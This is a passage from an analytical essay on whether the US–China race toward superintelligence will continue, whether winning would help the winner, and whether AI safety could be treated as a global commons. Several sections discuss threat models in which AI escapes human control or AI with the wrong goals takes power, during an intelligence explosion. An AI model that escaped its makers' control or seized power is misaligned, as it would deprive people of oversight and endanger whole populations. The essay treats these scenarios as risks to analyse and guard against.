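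Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race, because the more a state worries about catastrophe, the more reason it may have to deploy first. If it puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%, deploying first gains it an extra 0.1 × *D*, which is 10 in the first row and 20 in the second. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. Several rivals can each believe they are the most careful, even though only one of them can be right.

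Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise estimates of *D*, which does not affect the comparison between leading and following.

The argument leaves out the case in which the rival holds back. A state that deploys inside the suicide region expects to lose 10 or 60, but it would lose nothing if both states held back. This makes the situation a trust dilemma, and the size of the catastrophe matters after all. Tan avoids this conclusion by treating the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before the race begins.

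Tan's assumption has some merit. If both states expect the prize to grow until it justifies the risk, each has a reason to deploy just before the other would, and then earlier still, so restraint could break down at progressively earlier dates. But this happens only if they expect the prize to grow that large, which they would not if the potential catastrophe were bad enough.

The result also depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower kept 40% of the prize, the value at which leading becomes better than following would rise from 20 to 100. If the follower kept half, leading would not be better at any value.

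Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of disaster. This fits the model, but we would also expect it if leaders did not believe the experts.

### Capability is hard to count

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are closely integrated and often work the same way. To check military systems, inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets.

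A system's capabilities are hard to judge even with its maker's cooperation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR got extensive access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American inspector in a Chinese one, would presumably see less evidence and trust it less.

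The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

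Results on test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, meaning the length of tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A cautious defence ministry that had to guess at a rival's progress would probably plan for the longer horizon.

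Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, argues that a faster and more open race could make the world more stable. She thinks the danger comes mainly from a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. Kreps's proposal also requires openness, which tends to be one of the first things lost in a close race.

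States may not need to measure exactly what a rival's AI can do, because training the largest models takes many chips and large data centres, which are easier to find than software. But this may not last, since Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

### Stopping would cost growth

Investors expect to profit from the AI systems that worry strategists. Missiles, by contrast, earn no money, so a treaty that limits them saves a government money. Chatham House reports private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and projected total AI investment of $98 billion in China for 2025. It cites industry estimates that the largest data-centre operators would spend $527 billion worldwide in 2026. The European Union, by comparison, set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act.

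This money creates opposition to restraint well beyond the two leading powers. Chatham House finds that the European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, and that many poorer countries care more about access to AI than restricting it. A government that stopped while others continued would give up economic growth as well as a military advantage.

But much of the growth could come from using AI widely, which doesn't require the most powerful system. China's economic planners compare AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Businesses could still find many new uses for existing models if new capabilities were limited. Vaynman and Volpe write that companies could profit from common standards if governments paid more for compliant systems and barred non-compliant ones from their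 markets.

The losses from restraint would therefore depend on where the limit was set. A ban on superintelligence alone would take little from a hospital or a factory today, but it would hurt companies that have built data centres expecting much stronger models. Those companies also have the most money to spend on lobbying.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best reason to expect the race to get faster is AI's growing role in building its successors. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

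The same delay leaves a country further behind at the faster pace. A country six months behind would have had a little over half the leader's time horizon at the old rate, but would have less than a third at the new one. The trend is also more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though METR may have used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, which could change the result.

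METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

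If progress depends only on how good a country's AI already is, a follower takes the same path as the leader and stays the same number of months behind. The gap in capability still widens, because each month brings more progress than the last. When progress is fastest, a lead of a few months could matter more than a lead of several years does today, so both sides have a reason to hurry.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow, calling it "far from inevitable". Better AI provides more research labour, which has to produce more research progress, which has to produce better AI. The first step has been stronger than Davidson expected. The second could still weaken, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour does not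 supply it.

There are other reasons for doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends on this sort of judgment, which developers find harder to train because they cannot check the answers automatically. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had suggested. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who expect espionage to erode a leader's advantage, so a lead might not last long.

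A doubling of research speed at one company is a large change, even if the speed rises no further. It means the race will probably intensify over the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after that.

### Who gains from race talk

Politicians and companies can benefit from talk of a race whether or not it is accurate. Transformer quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks on Washington's "open secret": "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Its article describes several cases:

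- Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the American military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. Its AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.
- Opponents of a California bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a vast state project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

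The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, similarly argues that presenting AI development as an arms race wins American firms support from their own government and perhaps from other governments.

The warnings may still be true, and the people who profit from them may believe them. Companies also use the language of a race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Nvidia's policy would serve its commercial interest but also help to equip the supposed enemy. So domestic gain helps to explain why the language of a race persists, but not why governments would always act on it.

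### A story that could make itself true

Some sceptics go further and doubt that both countries were ever racing to superintelligence. *When the chips are down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) traces how American technology companies have used the story of a race to promote their policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes elsewhere, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy shifted around 2021 and 2022 from preventing the misuse of AI in general to slowing China.

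Transformer, whose article draws on the April paper, notes that China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would probably require. The United States has not acted entirely as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

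The story that China is racing could nevertheless become true. If Americans believe it, they build faster and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials who favour caution then find it harder to make their case, and China starts to race in earnest. Some direct evidence supports the middle of this sequence. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American government published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it describes the kind of effect the theory predicts.

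The evidence of Chinese restraint is inconclusive. China has fewer advanced chips and less capital, so its emphasis on practical uses may reflect these constraints more than its preferences. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. A government with a secret programme would also be unlikely to describe it in a published plan.

How the story of a race began may no longer matter much. Data centres, export controls and military contracts now exist, and each side can point to the other's. Dropping the language of a race would remove one source of fear but leave these in place.

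### A race without a finish line

Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that the AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no clear end point. Progress is continuous, researchers don't agree on what AGI is, and being first to build it may bring only a brief advantage, since a rival might start selling an equivalent system a few months later.

If that is right, wide adoption may matter more than being first. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of contest to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country in such a contest has reason to make its systems reliable and sell them widely, while one that expects a decisive breakthrough would want to keep them secret. The winner-takes-all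 assumption behind the suicide region would also be wrong, because a runner-up with a good share of the market would still get much of the benefit.

A race without a finish line has no natural end. Companies competing for customers would still want the best model, and many small advances could eventually produce AI that people cannot control. The race may also turn out to have a finish line, with no clear warning of where it is, if AI starts to improve itself with little human help. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", but METR's findings of November 2026 make that look premature.

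### What would outlast a change of mind

If both governments became convinced that superintelligence would probably escape human control, there would still be no authority above states, and ordinary AI would still be profitable. These are reasons to expect permanent competition, but not necessarily for superintelligence. States could keep competing over chips, exports and drones while avoiding the one system that both considered suicidal to build.

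Governments would also still struggle to measure a rival's AI, and as in any trust dilemma, this could keep two frightened governments racing. Better ways to check each other's AI would end this pressure, whatever anyone believes about the danger.

Tan's argument, as stated, implies that the race will end only when somebody deploys AGI, however alarmed the competitors become. But if joint restraint is also an option, alarm can stop the race, provided both sides share it. The argument that an early lead compounds also depends on what governments believe, because a head start is worth nothing to a government that expects to lose control of what it builds. Politicians would also gain less at home from talk of a race if voters came to fear the technology more than they feared China.

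The forecast that the race will continue is better supported for AI in general than for superintelligence. On present evidence, the race is likely to intensify in the near term, because research is speeding up and neither government has shown that it considers the danger great enough to stop. Whether either government should want to win depends on what the winner would get.

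## Whether the winning country would be better off

Most people who want their country to win the AI race fear what would happen if it lost. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. He accepts that superintelligence could escape human control, but thinks the United States should race anyway, because a state that holds back may end up ruled by one that did not, and because only a country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful.

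### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
2. China could get there first if it tried.
3. An authoritarian state with that advantage could make its rule permanent.
4. A treaty against building superintelligence would not hold.
5. A country with a long lead could spend part of it on safety.

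He concludes that the democracies should build the longest lead they can and then use it to enforce safety rules on everybody else.

The military premise depends on rapid progress. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated researchers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two sides had roughly equal numbers of troops and tanks, but 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, compared with 292 on the coalition side. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were rapidly improving itself. He suggests that tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear weapons on the ground, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile launched.

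He thinks China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He fears above all that a Chinese victory would lead to a dictatorship that never ends. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or join a coup, but robots programmed to obey one ruler would not do either.

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win outright through a secret crash programme.

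Safety then has to come from the lead itself. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems, and keep first place, while a country two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in exchange for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

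This argument supports a long lead but not a close race. Aschenbrenner himself says a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Marine Corps University, also argues that the "Free World" should win but acknowledges that existential risks would remain for any winner.

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the Perry World House volume. She argues that moving faster would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while unsure of each other's strength and intentions. She also expects AGI to help governments simulate the results of their actions, such as the economic damage that sanctions would do at home or the political effects of a blockade. If rivals ran similar simulations,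 she expects they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that rivals can see each other's test results and the scale of each other's training. If AGI comes much sooner, as the recent acceleration suggests it might, there will be no long period of uncertainty to shorten. She also admits that a state could lose out by disclosing its progress while its rival kept quiet. Miles Brundage notes in the same volume that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and study, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Even if Kreps is right, the stability she describes would benefit both rivals. Her argument therefore supports developing AI quickly and openly, but it doesn't give either country a reason to want to win.

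### What a lead would be worth

Much of the value of winning depends on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. If James Fearon is right that it could not, a lead is worth far less than Aschenbrenner supposes. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemies'. Nuclear weapons changed this because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Despite its superiority, the United States has not even persuaded North Korea to give up its weapons. Even a huge economic boom caused by AI would not make China easier to conquer.

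Aschenbrenner relies partly on better missile defence. Fearon replies that even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. A frightened government could smuggle small weapons into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed. American missile defences appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. But a defender needs time to prepare these alternatives, and a very sudden leap in AI might not allow it.

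Fearon's argument also has limits. He accepts that AI could help a country take territory that matters less to its opponent, and that it could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. Most countries have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Losing the race could therefore still harm a country, though for a nuclear power it would probably not mean conquest.

Some dangers would remain for the winner. Fearon worries more about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons than about one great power disarming another, and beating China would not make a country safe from terrorists. He also says he has no considered view about AI that acts on its own behalf. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities and people to lose. An AI system outside human control might have neither, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. Fearon's doubts therefore give more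 reason to expect less benefit from winning than to expect less danger from competing.

### Whether a lead would last

Building more powerful AI first may not be enough for a state to dominate its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with hypothetical numbered levels of AI. A state with level 30 AI might be able to dominate a state with level 15, but it could have little power over one with level 29. On this view, dominance depends on the size of the gap, which a rival can keep small in several ways.

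A rival could catch up through theft. The leading AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where level five means keeping out a determined and well-funded state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that fixes made over a few months could get them to level four or five. A rival can also train its own model on the answers that a better model gives to ordinary customers. This is called distillation, and it makes catching up cheaper than leading.

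Aschenbrenner was very worried about theft. He thought an engineer could explain the most valuable algorithms in an hour-long call, and that China might steal a finished AI system capable of doing AI research, take fewer precautions with it and reach superintelligence first. He proposed locking down the laboratories. If that fails, American efforts to race ahead will also speed up China's progress.

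China might even prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House volume that it could then copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories but would not want to stop them.

Rendall and colleagues name being overtaken as one of the three risks of a race, along with war and loss of control. At most one country can win, and the leading country may not win if its talk of a race provokes its rival into a serious effort.

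The best objection is that self-improving AI could open a wide gap before rivals could copy the leader's AI. If the leader were advancing fast enough, a stolen model would be out of date within weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but they point out that a state gets a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI, and it is most likely to lose control when the AI is improving that quickly.

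### The Manhattan Trap

Fearon attacks the idea of a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept it for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing self-defeating. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this, and they put their own survival first.
3. A state about to lose the race therefore has a strong reason to attack the leader's AI programme.
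4. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which is also when people are most likely to lose control.
5. Anyone who could overpower every foreign army could also overpower everyone at home.
6. A state that cares about its survival and its political system should therefore prefer that nobody race.

The attack could be limited to data centres or chip factories, using computer sabotage or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres are probably too large to conceal and China's spies too good. Or China might expect to win, but then it would have to be close behind, and the United States would not have the long lead that Aschenbrenner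 wants. China will keep up if it can steal American research, but will have more reason to attack if it can't.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might not work, and a missile strike on a nuclear power over research that looks harmless would be extremely risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

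A serious problem for Aschenbrenner's deal is that China would have the most to gain by attacking when an American victory became clear. He expects China to accept the offer because it will know it can't win. But China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it without consequences. The deal might still be better for China than a nuclear war, but it is much harder to say whether China would see it that way during a crisis. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

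The premise about control is partly a matter of definition. If an AI system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, losing control of it would put its makers in mortal danger. It is less obvious that losing control would be likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual progress would give rivals time to copy the leader or stop it, so only a sudden leap could produce a decisive advantage. Methods of control that work on today's systems may not work on systems many times more capable, and a sudden leap would leave no time to develop new ones.

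Aschenbrenner could reply that a two-year lead might be decisive without such a leap. But progress would then have to be slow enough for the leader to stay in control and too fast for rivals to react, and there may be no speed that meets both conditions.

Under the premise about power at home, Aschenbrenner's fear of dictators applies to the winning country too. A superintelligence would make a coup much easier for the few people who controlled it, whether they ran a company, a government project or a security agency. Katzke and Futerman add that a race leaves little room for public debate or oversight. Fearon doubts that AI will have almost unlimited powers, but says that if it did, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

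Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitution would prevent this. He may be right that abuse would be less likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman show that an American victory would not guarantee democracy's survival, though they do not show that it would be as bad for freedom as a Chinese victory. The people deciding whether to race may also be those who would hold power afterwards, so they could see a danger to citizens as an opportunity for themselves.

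### Whether a lead would buy safety

A government will use a lead to make AI safer only if it wants safety. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Brundage adds that the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looks back at Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected security to tighten, but the United States loosened its export controls, and research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens his case for optimism about safety.

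Racing for a lead also shortens the time to prepare. Suppose the United States and China would each reach superintelligence in six years, but the United States could get there in four by racing. If China did not react, the United States would have a two-year lead to use for safety work, with more advanced systems to study than it would otherwise have had. If China sped up by the same amount, the lead would disappear and both countries would have two years less to prepare.

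Whether the lost time matters depends on how safety research advances. Those who favour racing say that researchers need powerful systems to study, and that these systems can eventually do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this seriously but reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that developers can use to decide when to stop, and these are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind.

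They also argue that solving the technical problem would not remove the other dangers. They list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- Somebody uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A rival starts a war to prevent AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- Competition leads people to hand over control to AI little by little.

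Better training methods directly address only the first of these. As an illustration, if each danger independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, though in reality the dangers may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI that reliably obeys its owner could make takeover by AI less likely but misuse more likely.

Aschenbrenner is partly right, because a country that was comfortably ahead, meant to be careful and had secured its laboratories could take precautions that a country in a close race could not. Those conditions are hard to meet, and racing does little to bring them about. A lead may not be necessary for safety, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised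 use of nuclear weapons.

### A worked example

To illustrate how these arguments fit together, suppose a government values winning at 100, joint restraint at 60, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. Let *d* be the chance that a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe, through war or loss of control.

If the two countries are evenly matched, each wins half the time. Without a catastrophe, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 on average, so with a risk *d* of catastrophe it is worth 60(1 − *d*). This is worse than joint restraint at any risk above zero.

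But suppose the rival will race whatever happens. If the government stops alone, the rival wins. If the rival racing by itself carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, stopping is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Racing is better than that until *d* reaches 70%. With *d* at 30%, for example, racing is worth 42, which is worse than 60 but better than 18.

For a country with an 80% chance of winning, however, racing is worth 84(1 − *d*), which is more than joint restraint is worth as long as *d* is below about 29%. A country this confident can therefore refuse an agreement even when it believes the race has a one in four chance of ending in catastrophe.

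All this changes if catastrophe is much worse than losing. In the last column of the table, catastrophe has a value of −1,000 instead of 0. Someone might choose that value if they considered the deaths of whole populations and everyone who would have lived after them.

| Racing beats the alternative until *d* reaches | Catastrophe worth 0 | Catastrophe worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, alternative is joint restraint | 0% | 0% |
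| Even odds, alternative is stopping alone | 70% | 13% |
| 80% favourite, alternative is joint restraint | 29% | 2% |
| 80% favourite, alternative is stopping alone | 79% | 15% |

A country that stops alone still faces the 10% risk from its rival. In the last column, joining the race is therefore worthwhile for an evenly matched country only if it adds no more than about three percentage points to that risk, or about five for the favourite.

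The other disputes change the numbers too. If Fearon is right, winning brings less and losing does less harm. With winning at 70, losing at 50 and catastrophe back at 0, the favourite prefers joint restraint once *d* passes 9%, and an evenly matched country would rather stop alone once *d* passes 25%. If the favourite's racing provokes the rival into an equal effort, its 84 falls to 60, before counting the risk of catastrophe. And if a victory that ends in dictatorship at home is worth only 20 to the citizens, the favourite's citizens are better off with joint restraint when the chance that victory ends this way is above three in eight, even if *d* is zero.

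### How both sides can be partly right

Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether joint restraint is possible. He thinks a treaty would fail, so he mostly compares racing with stopping alone, while they think a treaty could work and mostly compare racing with joint restraint. In the example, an evenly matched country that faces a 30% risk and values catastrophe at 0 should agree with Aschenbrenner about the first comparison and with Katzke and Futerman about the second.

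The same numbers also support Aschenbrenner's fear of cheating. If one country keeps an agreement while the other secretly races, the cheater is certain to win but runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 90 to it, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. Both countries would be tempted, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation disappears if catastrophe is worth −300 or lower. At −1,000, for example, cheating is worth −10. Two governments that agree about every probability can therefore still disagree about whether a treaty could last if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

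Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. They suppose that a government concerned only with survival would regard domination by China as no better than human extinction. Such a government would build superintelligence, because it would prefer a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would make not building it the better choice.

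But the conclusion depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back leaves an 18% chance of domination and a 2% chance of extinction. The United States should then hold back, even without an agreement, if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than domination but leave this out of their calculations, so their case against racing is more cautious than it might have been.

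They present that case as a series of changes to a country's payoffs, where only the ranking of the numbers is meant to matter.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
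| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a trust dilemma. Making a race between two countries more dangerous does not by itself change the game, because each would still do better by racing, whatever the other did. The result depends on doubting the value of the prize and on expecting cooperation to work, which Aschenbrenner disputes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have strengthened the case by also counting the risk that a country racing alone loses control of its AI.

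They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and argue that such certainty is unrealistic because what one country does affects what the other does. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. Two numbers in their table of payoffs seem to be the wrong way round, since the printed table implies that a country should hold back whatever its rival does. With those numbers swapped, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is low because they rate a race as almost as bad for a country as being left behind. Someone who feared Chinese rule much more than a race would need far more assurance that the rival would hold back.

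A country might be better off after winning if it kept control of its AI, avoided war and stayed free at home. Racing might still have been unwise, since the country could not have known beforehand that it would be so lucky. The case for racing is strongest for a clear favourite that thinks the risk is small and sees no hope of an agreement. It is weak for two countries that are nearly level in the race, which is also when each is most afraid to stop.

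## What it means to call AI, or safety from it, a global commons

About four in five people live outside the United States and China, but a catastrophe caused by either country's AI would reach them too. Some researchers therefore want governments to treat AI, or safety from it, as a global commons, a domain or resource that no state owns and all states depend on. The idea comes partly from law, which already gives a few places this status, and partly from the work of economists, who have long studied why people ruin things they share.

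### Places that no state owns

*The planetary commons* (Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues, 2024) lists four recognised global commons: the high seas and deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and, less clearly, the atmosphere. No single body of law covers all four. Lawyers sometimes describe such places as belonging to nobody (*res nullius*) and sometimes as belonging to everybody (*res communes*).

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica. Some of the claims overlap, and other countries recognise none of them, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. *The Antarctic Treaty*, in force since 1961, set this dispute aside without settling it. Claimants kept their existing claims, but no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty lasts. The treaty also reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and weapons tests, and protects scientific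 research.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind". Every state may go there and none may claim territory. The parties may not put nuclear weapons in orbit, and they must open their stations on the Moon to visits from parties that do the same. A state is also responsible for what its private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. A similar rule for AI would make the American government responsible for what American AI laboratories do.

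The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, part of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, goes further by declaring the deep seabed beyond national limits, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". An international authority holds the rights on everyone's behalf and must share the financial benefits fairly. The water above the seabed remains open to all.

*Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons?* (Goehring, 2021) attributes much of the confusion in this debate to two different uses of "global commons", a term with no authoritative definition. Soldiers and diplomats use it in an "enabling" sense, for places like the high seas that anyone may enter. Economists tend to use it in a "constraining" sense, for things like the seabed that people own or govern together, so nobody may take whatever they want. Countries that would be bound by the constraining sense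 have been less willing to accept it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the Moon part of the common heritage of mankind, but only 18 countries had joined by 2021, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

Calling AI a commons could therefore support opposite policies. In the enabling sense, everyone would be free to build superintelligence, while in the constraining sense, anyone who wanted to build it would first need everyone else's consent.

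Location is another problem with calling AI a global commons, because the recognised commons lie outside national borders and data centres are inside them. Rockström and colleagues address the same problem with the Amazon rainforest, which helps to regulate the planet's climate but grows on national territory. They propose a wider category, the "planetary commons", which would include any natural system that keeps the Earth livable, wherever it is. By the same reasoning, whether AI is a common concern would depend on who bears the danger, not on where the machines are. Rockström and colleagues expect state sovereignty to be a barrier even for forests, and it would probably be a higher one for a technology that governments regard as a source of military power.

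### Pastures and public goods

Economists classify goods by asking whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether it is practical to keep people out.

| | Owners can keep people out | Nobody can keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an AI chip | Common-pool resource: fish in the ocean |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a model sold by subscription | Public good: a stable climate |

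People tend to overuse common-pool resources. They tend to underpay for public goods, because those who contribute nothing get the benefit anyway.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the first problem famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, so he gains 0.8 while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, and together they destroy the pasture. Hardin thought only private ownership or government regulation could prevent this.

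The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that there was another. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Hardin had described a pasture without any rules. The fisheries, irrigation systems and alpine pastures that Ostrom studied had rules, which the users had made for themselves, and some had lasted for centuries. She found that the long-lived ones tended to have eight things in common:

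1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in line with what they contribute.
3. Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
4. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties are in proportion to the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
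8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, nested in layers.

### What people share in AI

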